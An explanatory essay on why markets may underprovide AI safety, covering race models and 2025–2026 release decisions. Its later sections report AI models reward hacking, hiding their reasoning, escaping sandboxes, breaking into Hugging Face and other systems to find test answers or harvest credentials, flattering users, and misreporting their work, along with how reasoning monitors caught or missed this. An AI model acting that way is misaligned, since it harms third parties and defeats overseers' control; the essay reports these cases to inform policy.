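The provider's safety training helps every firm, but the provider receives only part of the benefit, through the fees it negotiates with each firm. The firms might gladly pay together for a safer model, but each bargains alone. Suppose the firms pay by subscription, the provider gets half of the gain, and general examples transfer only weakly to each firm's work (10,000 are worth 100 specific ones). As long as the firms also do their own training, the provider buys only a quarter of the general examples that would maximise the industry's profit. The firms then make up the difference themselves, so the chatbots are just as safe but the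 safety costs more. If the firms rely entirely on the provider, any shortfall makes the chatbots less safe.

In Tsoy's model, if a regulator split the firms' existing legal liability between them and the provider, spending on safety would stay the same because the provider would charge higher fees to cover its share.

The model's most important limit is that Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. He studies small, frequent errors, such as rude replies or unqualified advice, for which it is reasonable to assume that more training steadily lowers the accident rate. A firm can count customer complaints about these errors and decide whether more training is worth the money, but nobody can count catastrophes that way. Tsoy also assumes that accidents hurt firms financially, and his main comparison with what is best for the market ignores direct harm to consumers.

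### Why the incentives may be weaker in AI

Askell and colleagues gave reasons in 2019 to expect the market to do less for safety in AI than in older industries. Just as passengers cannot judge the safety of the software that flies their plane, customers cannot easily judge the safety of a complex AI model. Customers could wait to see which products cause accidents, but that is too late if an accident cannot be undone. Developers may not know how safe a model is either. Anthropic warns that it may discover some of a model's abilities only after release.

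Rapid AI development makes this worse, because customers need time to notice failures and switch products, and courts need years to decide cases. If one system gave its developer a sudden and very large lead, the developer might no longer care much what customers thought.

Drug companies also gain a lot from being first to sell a new product, but they do not usually skip safety testing to be first. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers have together made drug companies pay for more of the harm their failures cause. In that case, the market works well partly because of these rules, and evidence from mature industries is a poor guide to how AI companies would behave without them.

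### A test for any harm

Asking whether the market makes AI "safe" is too vague to be useful, because market pressure varies so much between harms. It is better to ask, for each harm, whether the buyer sees it, suffers from it and knows who is responsible. A buyer who meets all three conditions has a reason to demand a safer product and knows which company to demand it from.

| Harm | Does the buyer see it? | Does the buyer suffer it? | Does the buyer know whom to blame? | Market pressure |
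|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding assistant deletes a company's files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strong |
| A travel agency's chatbot misstates a refund rule | Yes, once travellers complain | Partly, through refunds and lost business | Usually, though the agency and the developer may blame each other | Fairly strong |
| A chatbot slowly worsens a user's mental health | Often not | Yes | Rarely, since there are other possible causes | Weak |
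| A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers | Yes, and wants it | No | It makes no difference, since the buyer has no complaint | Very weak |
| A model hides its real aims until it can act on them | No | Yes, along with everyone else | Possibly, but too late | Very weak |

The answers to the test can change. If independent researchers measure a mental health risk and publish the results, buyers can see it, and a large business customer can often see problems that an individual user cannot. Because its staff care, a company may also prevent harms that fail all three parts of the test, as Askell and colleagues expect many to do, but it will have to pay for that work itself.

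## Who bears the cost when AI does harm, and why rivals race

When a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer, the hospital pays for the repairs, and the developer may never hear about it. Economists who think markets provide too little safety point to four mechanisms: harm falls on outsiders, a company cannot lose more than it owns, some harm arrives late or cannot be traced, and rivals can use safety knowledge without paying for it. These can affect even a company with careful managers, and racing between developers adds to them.

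### Harm to outsiders

Developers leave part of the harm to the public, and each also ignores the losses its risks could cause other developers. If three developers each add to the risk of a disaster that would ruin all three, each counts only its own third of the industry's losses.

Prices correct some of this. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows how, using a model of an economy where firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. An agent may divert part of that capacity to a task its owner did not want, such as passing an evaluation without solving the real problem. When many agents do this, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable, so an agent that cares partly about its firm's profit diverts less.

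But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm at once, and each investor takes that chance as given because its own agents barely change it. Firms may therefore install more AI capacity than is good for society. However, in an example with two industries, Pinter finds that the market invests too little in AI in one of them, and that a small charge on AI capacity helps in one industry and does damage in the other. To see which case is realistic, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers. Their central answers, which are only guesses, implied little diversion for now. The example is still a good reason not to assume that any tax on AI will help just because there is an externality.

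### Losses capped at what the company owns

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion in harm, and it can halve that risk for $20 billion. Doing so would spare society $50 billion in expected harm (0.5% of $10 trillion), two and a half times the price. But the company can lose only the $1 trillion it is worth, so its own expected loss would fall by only $5 billion (0.5% of $1 trillion), and it declines to spend the $20 billion.

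Even perfect courts would not change the company's decision, because they cannot collect more than the company is worth. The company would buy the measure if it cost less than $5 billion, or if the company were worth more than $4 trillion. A larger disaster would not change the decision either. If the harm were $100 trillion, the measure would be worth $500 billion to society but still only $5 billion to the company.

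The cap also changes which dangers a company works on. For example, a company might consider two precautions that cost $2 billion each. One removes a 1% risk of a $300 billion accident and is worth $3 billion to both the company and society. The other removes a 0.1% risk of the $10 trillion disaster and is worth $10 billion to society but $1 billion to the company, so the company buys only the first.

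The arithmetic leaves out some reasons the company might be more careful. Its managers would have to live through the disaster too. Investors who own shares in thousands of companies would lose money on their other holdings, so they have a reason to want the company to spend the $20 billion. But they would have to know about the risk, and each of them owns too little of the company to push hard for the spending.

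### Harm that comes late or cannot be traced

Private companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose a model will cause $10 billion of harm in ten years. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year counts this as $3.9 billion today. If the victims have a one in four chance of proving which model was responsible, the figure drops to about $1 billion, and the company will not spend more than that on prevention. Some discounting is reasonable because society also prefers to pay later, but at a rate of 3% the same harm would count as $7.4 billion.

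Delay can also make carelessness look like good management. Suppose ten developers skip an expensive safeguard, and each then faces a 5% risk every year of a ruinous accident. After three years, eight or nine of the ten will probably have had no accident, and they will have grown faster than their careful rivals. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* describes this effect in very competitive markets where being first pays well. Such markets tend to reward risk-taking, which may become common among the firms that survive. The report also describes the empirical evidence on underinvestment as scarce, so this part of the case rests mainly on theory.

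### Safety knowledge that rivals can use for free

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues extend the idea of a public good to the whole world. They compare AI safety with a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, which benefit people in every country.

Suppose a method for detecting when a model hides its aims would cost $300 million to develop and would save each of three developers $150 million. Together they would save $450 million, so the work is worth doing. But no developer will do it alone, and each has a reason to wait in case another does. A developer could develop the method and keep it secret, but then its rivals would go on selling models that might deceive people.

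The problem disappears if one party gains enough to cover the full cost itself. A developer that expected to save $350 million would fund the method even if its rivals got it free. Economists call a group with such a member a privileged group, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may form one for AI safety, because a disaster would harm them so much. They add that states acting alone may provoke others to race, and that some safety methods also make AI more capable, so a government that publishes them may help a rival's military.

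### The first race model

A single developer with no rivals would still neglect harm to outsiders, damage exceeding what the company is worth, and harm that nobody could trace to it. Competition further discourages care, because a developer that takes its time may lose to one that does not.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work builds on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0. When e is 0, a team doesn't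 care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If it cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s times e. In return it accepts an extra risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happen with probability 1/n. The gain and the cost balance when

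s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e falls to one half, two teams take every precaution and the risk vanishes, but five teams still run a 60% risk. Each extra team makes it less likely that any particular team will win, so each has less reason to worry about the quality of its own AI.

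The oddest result is that more information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams and the same values (μ and e both 1), the risk rises from 50% to 67% once teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's. A team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to take risks. This is weak support for secrecy, because the result depends on the assumption that the slightest lead wins for certain. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, allows for luck and finds that public knowledge of capabilities often makes the race safer, because teams that learn they are far apart compete less hard.

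### Splitting resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people can. Each firm has limited resources and divides them once between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises the firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Investing in safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe ("doom" in the paper), but slows the firm down.

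When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes more of them to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in doom if it arrives. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda said in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the paper's three authors work. With more rivals, a firm has more competitors to outrun and is less likely to reach AGI first, which is when its own precautions matter most.

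Beyond a critical number of firms, the race continues even though the firm that achieves AGI can expect to lose by it. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is worth $1 trillion to the company that builds it, and a catastrophe would cost each company's owners $3 trillion, counting their lives. If there are few firms and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, the winner can expect to gain $200 billion (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3, in trillions). If more firms enter and the chance rises to 30%, the winner can expect to lose $200 billion. But a company whose rival builds AGI faces the same danger without the prize, and can expect to lose $900 billion. Each company therefore keeps racing, although all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI.

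This could explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about catastrophe while spending billions to develop AI faster. Hypocrisy is another explanation, but the model doesn't assume it.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also lower the chance of doom if the number of firms is below the critical number, and raise it if the number is above. One explanation is that a firm with few rivals expects AGI to be worth having, so it has something valuable to protect when it gets more to spend. Limits on computing power could therefore make a crowded industry safer and an industry with few firms more dangerous. A regulator would have to know which kind of industry it was dealing with, and nobody has measured the critical number for the real industry.

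Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several other policies can help in some circumstances:

- Mergers reduce the number of racers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. The cost is weaker competition on price.
- A firm that convincingly commits to spend more on safety and move more slowly can lead its rivals to slow down too. The commitment has to be one that the firm could not quietly drop.
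- A government project that puts safety ahead of speed can provide a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious. A public project in a hurry would be one more racer.

More firms do not always mean more danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete through an activity that threatens all of them if it passes some unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. Anyone who wants to break up or merge AI companies for safety should first say whether the industry resembles this model or one in which more firms increase the danger.

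### How much of the racing comes from the prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons for racing: each developer counts only part of the danger its speed creates, and developers compete for commercial leadership. Gan models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human scientists in every field.

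Suppose three developers are deciding whether to accept one more month of delay, and they discount later profits at 0.25% a month. Under a rule that slowed all three together, they would accept the delay if it cut the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. (The total hazard is the sum of the monthly risks, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when the risk is small.) A developer acting alone counts only a third of the reduction, so it requires three times as much, or 0.75 points. It would also lose ground in the contest, which raises the requirement by another 7.5 points. It therefore refuses the delay unless the hazard falls by about 8.3 points, 33 times what the common rule requires. The requirement for a developer acting alone is N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π, where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ how strongly a head start improves the odds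 of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers under one common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three developers, but speed does not help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
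| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

These figures are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that three racing developers would spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan also leaves out revenue from customers, and a company that spent 95% of its computing power on research would earn very little. The useful result is the comparison, in which removing the contest removes most of the danger, because late profits and ignored hazard are not enough to make anyone hurry that much. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the contest explains 44% of the gap between racing and the common rule, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the two causes, compared with 65% in the main case.

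Gan is less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow if one company slows down. If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls to 57%, compared with 6% when the rule binds all three. If the prize is worth less than three times what each company would keep without winning it, rivals respond to a small slowdown by speeding up.

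### When rivals slow down by themselves

In the models of Armstrong and of Bueno de Mesquita, firms choose once and cannot react to each other. Real developers watch their rivals for years, which can help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

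When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or match their pace to progress in safety, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and a leading firm will pause until safety catches up, without any government involvement. Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier to sustain, so there is a case for funding safety research even if companies decide for themselves when to slow down.

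Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can develop a model internally and reveal it only after a delay can build a large lead before its rival notices. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), where a firm that stops can never restart, slow detection also raises the risk, because each firm keeps going in the hope that the other will give up. In both papers, restraint depends on the firms understanding the danger, since a firm that mistakes a high risk for a low one will race anyway.

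### Learning about a danger by waiting or by using it

The race models assume that developers understand the danger, but much of the dispute is about how to find out what it is. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider a society that learns about a technology's risks over time and conclude, as Gan summarises, that it should adopt the technology gradually. The economist Joshua Gans (2025) replied in *Economic Policy* that people also learn from using a technology, which generally favours faster adoption.

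Suppose ten industries could each gain $10 billion a year from a new AI system, but there is a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw that would do $60 billion of damage in every industry that uses it. If all ten adopt it now, they gain $100 billion but expect $120 billion in damage, so they should not. If a year of laboratory research would reveal the flaw, they should wait a year. If only real use would reveal it, they learn nothing by waiting, and one industry should try the system now. The trial has an expected cost of $2 billion and an 80% chance of showing that all ten can use the system and gain $100 billion a year.

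Much therefore depends on where the knowledge comes from and whether a trial can stay small, which might not be possible for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. Gan also cites Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), who treat the two kinds of learning together and derive a speed limit that changes as a firm learns.

Companies may run trials too early or too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms release AI too early when being first is a large advantage, and that they are more likely to do so when their systems are similar. But a firm may also wait and let a rival make the expensive mistakes. In the example above, one industry pays for the trial and the other nine learn from it for free.

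### One prize or many

The outcome in these models depends on how much a company gains by being first. RAND, a research organisation, describes two views of AGI. In one, rivals copy the leader and invest until its early lead disappears, as has happened with earlier technologies. In the other, the leader uses AGI to secure its position permanently.

Today's market, with its falling prices and easy switching between chatbots, looks more like the gradual version. In Gan's model, a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If this effect were half as strong, three developers would spend 8% of their computing power on research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 49%, still far above the 6% under a common rule.

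However, the race depends on what developers and their investors believe about the prize. If they wrongly expect the winner to take everything, they will cut the same corners as if they were right.

### When safety work saves time

Some safety work also improves the product, so safety spending often doesn't slow a firm down, though Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume it always does. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) concludes from this overlap that competition should produce considerable safety spending against many types of accident. The paper still argues that developers neglect forward-looking research on catastrophic risks, which customers don't notice.

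Better safety methods may also lead developers to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if developers didn't change speed. But they respond by increasing capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. This offsets about a quarter of the benefit, so more productive safety research is still worth having.

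### Whether the firms share the catastrophe

Companies may keep racing even if they think the race could kill them. If a rival's AI would destroy a company just as surely as its own would, the size of the disaster does not affect whether the company wants to be first. In the formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the catastrophe appears in every player's calculation and cancels out. The paper also cites Growiec and Prettner (2025), who find that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient and less willing to invest in reducing that risk.

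The cancellation fails if a company's own entry adds to the danger. Suppose the company that stands to gain $1 trillion or lose $3 trillion faces one rival, which is already racing and has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. If only the winner's AI can do harm, and the company would be no more dangerous than its rival, joining the race adds no risk and brings an even chance of the prize, worth about $350 billion after accounting for the 30% risk. If the loser's AI can also cause a catastrophe, with its own 30% chance, joining raises the total risk from 30% to 51%. That adds an expected loss of $630 billion, while the chance at the prize is worth only $245 billion because the company is less likely to survive to enjoy it, so the company is better off staying out. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post, reaches this conclusion for a wider range of cases, including some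 in which both sides pausing is the only stable outcome.

Emery and colleagues find almost the reverse. The race they study becomes more dangerous when the loser's safety matters more, partly because weaker competitors cut more corners and partly because each competitor relies on the others' precautions. The results probably differ because these competitors cannot leave the race and choose only how careful to be, whereas the company in the example can stay out. A developer that has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres is more like a competitor that cannot leave, which suggests that restraint is easier to arrange before the money is spent.

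A disaster could also ruin only the company responsible, for example if courts made it pay and its customers left. Each company then has a much stronger reason to be careful. The race models are too pessimistic about this kind of harm, as long as the company has enough money to pay for the damage.

### How to recognise a race

Neither rapid progress nor large budgets prove that developers are racing in the harmful sense. A monopolist with impatient customers would also hurry, and large budgets may simply reflect demand.

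If a company tests its models for less time when a rival is about to release one, and for longer when it has a comfortable lead, competition is probably affecting safety. This comparison works best within one company, since some companies are more careful than others to begin with. In a race, the share of computing power that developers devote to safety should also fall when a strong new competitor appears, but outsiders can check this only if developers publish the figures, and hardly any do. Reports of rushed tests are consistent with a race, but they are weaker evidence than they seem because a company may also rush for reasons unrelated to rivals.

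Share prices could help show whether investors expect a single winner. If they do, a breakthrough at one developer should lower the share prices of its rivals. Those prices should hold up or rise if investors expect the technology to spread.

Developers' requests for regulation are harder to interpret. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite suspect that established companies want protection from newcomers. The content of the proposed rule helps to distinguish these motives. A company that wants to escape a race should accept a limit on its speed, with inspections, as long as its rivals do too, while one that wants protection will prefer paperwork that it can easily afford but a start-up cannot.

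## What companies have done when safety and release dates conflicted

The race models predict that a developer with close rivals will give up some safety for speed. This prediction can be checked against release practice, which is what a developer does between finishing a model and offering it (testing, reporting, delaying, restricting). The relevant facts in each episode are what the company knew, what it did, what its rivals were doing and what followed. Outsiders usually learn quickly what a company did, but they find out what it knew beforehand later, if at all, and mostly from the company's own account.

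### From GPT-2 to the rush for chatbots

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style. It withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, and instead released larger and larger versions over nine months while it watched for misuse. Before the full release, two computer scientists from Brown University trained and published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI published the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* counts the episode as the first of many alarms that also served as publicity, and notes that Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, led the team that built GPT-2. Whatever its motive, OpenAI gave up little by waiting, because it had no product to sell and no competitor was about to take its customers.

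The New York Times reported that in late 2022 OpenAI's leaders feared a rival would launch a chatbot first and told staff to get one ready within weeks, using a model older than GPT-4, which the company was still testing. ChatGPT came out on 30 November. Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine ten weeks later, and Google announced its own, Bard, in the same week. Some long conversations with Bing ended in threats or declarations of love, and Microsoft capped their length ten days after the launch. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a telescope, and Google's parent Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. Bloomberg later reported that a Google manager had overruled members of her team who concluded that Bard was not ready, an account she disputed.

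Three companies hurried releases within ten weeks, and at least one reportedly had an internal warning, which is close to what the race models describe. But customers and investors punished visible faults within days. OpenAI also didn't hurry every release, since it tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023.

### Shorter tests and late reports in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for evaluations that had once taken months. Some testers had less than a week to evaluate its o3 model. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the paper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster.

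Automated tests save time, but they find only what someone thought to look for, so they cannot fully replace two months of open-ended testing by people. The report is among the better evidence for a race because it compares one company with itself as competition grew. It isn't conclusive, because OpenAI was also releasing models more often by then, and a small update needs less testing than a new generation.

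Companies have also released models without first publishing a system card or model card, the document that describes a model's tests and known risks. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. In each case, people were using the model before any outsider could read the test results. This doesn't prove that the companies skipped the tests, and no known disaster followed.

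The withdrawn version of GPT-4o is a better-documented case, because OpenAI explained in detail what it had known. In late April 2025 it updated the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that the chatbot flattered them and agreed with almost anything, including delusions and reckless plans. Before the launch, automated tests had looked good and a trial group of users had liked the new version, but a few expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and it released the update on the basis of the good test results and user feedback. It began to withdraw the update three days later, called the decision to launch a mistake and said it would in future let such concerns block a release.

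Customer pressure partly worked here, because customers noticed the flattery and complained, and the company acted within days. But the trial group had preferred the flattering version. If the flattery had been a little subtler, user ratings would have counted in its favour, and the testers' unease would have been the only warning.

### Anthropic holds Mythos back

In early 2026, Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos, that had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to thezvi in *AI #163*. Releasing it to the public immediately might have caused chaos online. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic told an early internal version to try to escape from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment used for tests, the model got out and found a way to send an email.

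Anthropic held Mythos back from general sale and in April offered a preview to cybersecurity companies through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair widely used software before criminals had anything comparable. Tech Trenches reports that the delay lasted from February to June and quotes Amodei's later estimate that it probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

That estimate is plausible. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. A four-month wait is therefore about as long as free alternatives take to match a leading company's last model. Anthropic's growth slowed afterwards, from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, but the delay is unlikely to be the main reason because it ended before the third quarter began. Besides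 the data rules that customers disliked, thezvi points to the weak reception of several Claude models and an impressive competitor from OpenAI.

Anthropic's restriction of the model is the best case on record of a company giving up revenue for safety before anyone was hurt, though its motives are open to dispute. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic has told investors its growth will be limited more by computing power than by demand. A company short of chips loses less by keeping a large model off the market. Glasswing also advertised the model's power to the businesses that might buy it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi accepts that several of the company's cautious decisions were expensive, but suspects that circumstances outsiders could not see left it little choice in some of them. Tech Trenches reports that, despite the restriction, an unauthorised group got access on the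 day Anthropic announced the model.

### Repairs during training

While it was holding Mythos back, Anthropic was also finding faults in the way it trained models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is the company's unusually frank account of them. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on thousands of simulated tasks, called environments. If a task has a flaw, the model may learn to get the reward by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking.

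In February, Anthropic staff noticed that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training, changed the training environments and resumed from an earlier version of the model.

The larger problem was that by spring Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. In April it froze all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the system and made every repaired environment pass a new review. More than 10% of the environments in use had problems. The freeze did not necessarily stop training.

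Anthropic made a similar push on security in the same month, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That number equals about 3% of the 5,300 staff the company had in September. Its product teams stopped work on most new features until each team had met strict conditions. By early summer most teams had returned to their usual work.

To find out whether the repairs mattered, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its own flawed environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other computer systems, tampered with its scoring mechanism and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulated cyberattack scenarios. The experiment is good evidence that flawed training can produce dangerous behaviour. It overstates the danger of neglecting repairs for an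 ordinary month, since a real training run contains mostly sound environments, and Anthropic designed the experiment itself.

None of this followed a public accident, and no law required it. Some of it was also clearly in Anthropic's interest. A thief who copied Mythos would take the company's most valuable asset, and a model that cheats is a worse product. But the clean-up had gaps. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use, and in its security work Anthropic overlooked the outside firms that test its models.

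### The break-ins of July 2026

In July, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to sell was mainly responsible, but GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that outside organisations had also tested, played a smaller part.

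OpenAI had warnings before its AI agents got into Hugging Face. According to Fortune, METR, an organisation that measures how long AI models can work on their own, had found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR could not confidently assess it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one of the company's own teams noticed in late May that agents in training were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had meant to allow. The people who later led the security response did not understand how much this mattered. When the agents' activity knocked out an internal service on 4 July, security staff blocked the weakness they knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests. The agents were back on the internet the day OpenAI finished the rebuild, and inside Hugging Face within days.

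Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, nearly eight weeks after an agent first reached the internet without permission. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and announced it publicly on 21 July.

Cost does not explain much of this failure. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on much of its training and coding work, but not on these tests. It later calculated that the current version of the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had deliberately left other safeguards off to measure how much harm the models could do at their worst, but monitoring would not have spoiled that measurement. No release date was at stake either, since the main model was not for sale. OpenAI was moving fast in research, its staff failed to pass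 a warning upwards, and nobody seems to have weighed the danger against the schedule. Those habits could have come from competition or from ordinary disorganisation in a fast-growing company.

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its models had got into real computer systems during security tests run by an outside firm. The firm had told the models they had no internet access but had left a connection open by mistake. Four models were responsible, in exercises lasting about 10 to 34 hours, according to The Indian Express (2026). In one case a model gained administrator access, collected passwords and other credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. A few days later, British government testers reported a separate incident with an Anthropic model.

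Anthropic's explanations varied. According to a list by its critic Nathan Calvin that thezvi discusses, the company blamed the incidents mainly on the faulty setup in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. In its August report, Anthropic also blamed the models, which kept believing that the targets were simulated despite signs that they were real, and were willing to do damage to finish a narrow task. Accidents of this kind usually have several causes, and a company will be tempted to stress the one that is easiest to fix.

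### The pauses that followed

Both companies then slowed down, at some loss to themselves. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had tightened its internal controls "at the cost of research velocity". It paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to safety and security. It now requires monitoring for all training and tests in which a model as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. When the monitors raise one of the most serious alerts, staff must stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic paused security tests of unreleased models by outside firms, briefly paused its own tests, and shut down its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most of those environments were running again by the end of August.

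A day before the Hugging Face announcement, OpenAI described an earlier, smaller pause, in which it had stopped work with an unreleased model that escaped a sandbox and posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

In late September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. In one case they had taken public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. The immediate trigger was a smaller incident, in which an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions to question a public chatbot, according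 to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, compared with eight weeks in the summer, which suggests that the money and time OpenAI spent after July improved detection.

The pauses did not stop OpenAI from releasing products. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, within weeks of describing its largest training run as on hold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model a "new capability level". A company can pause a future model's training and still release a finished one, which may be safe to sell. But a buyer who read only about the pause could easily overestimate how much had stopped.

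### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI went further on 28 September and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less consistently honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to continue with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said in a statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

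The timing was awkward for sales because OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it likes to show new products, was the next day. Anthropic, its main rival for business customers, had launched Claude Opus 5.5 six days before, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* notes. OpenAI held back an improved model just after a competitor had released a strong one, which a company willing to sacrifice anything for speed would not do.

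OpenAI gave up only about seven weeks of one upgrade, though. GPT-6 Astra was only weeks old, OpenAI had added two smaller models to the same family a week earlier, and a spokesperson said more were coming soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was on sale by mid-November, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it second among all models. Customers would also have discovered and disliked the faults, so ordinary commercial sense could have led to the same decision.

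Still, OpenAI acted differently than it had with GPT-4o in 2025, which it released when the numbers were good and the only warning was testers' unease. In 2026 it had measurements of the problem and held the model back. Better tests probably explain part of the change. OpenAI was also under far more scrutiny, and executives from the largest AI companies were due to meet President Trump and the Speaker of the House the following day.

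### Why releases keep coming

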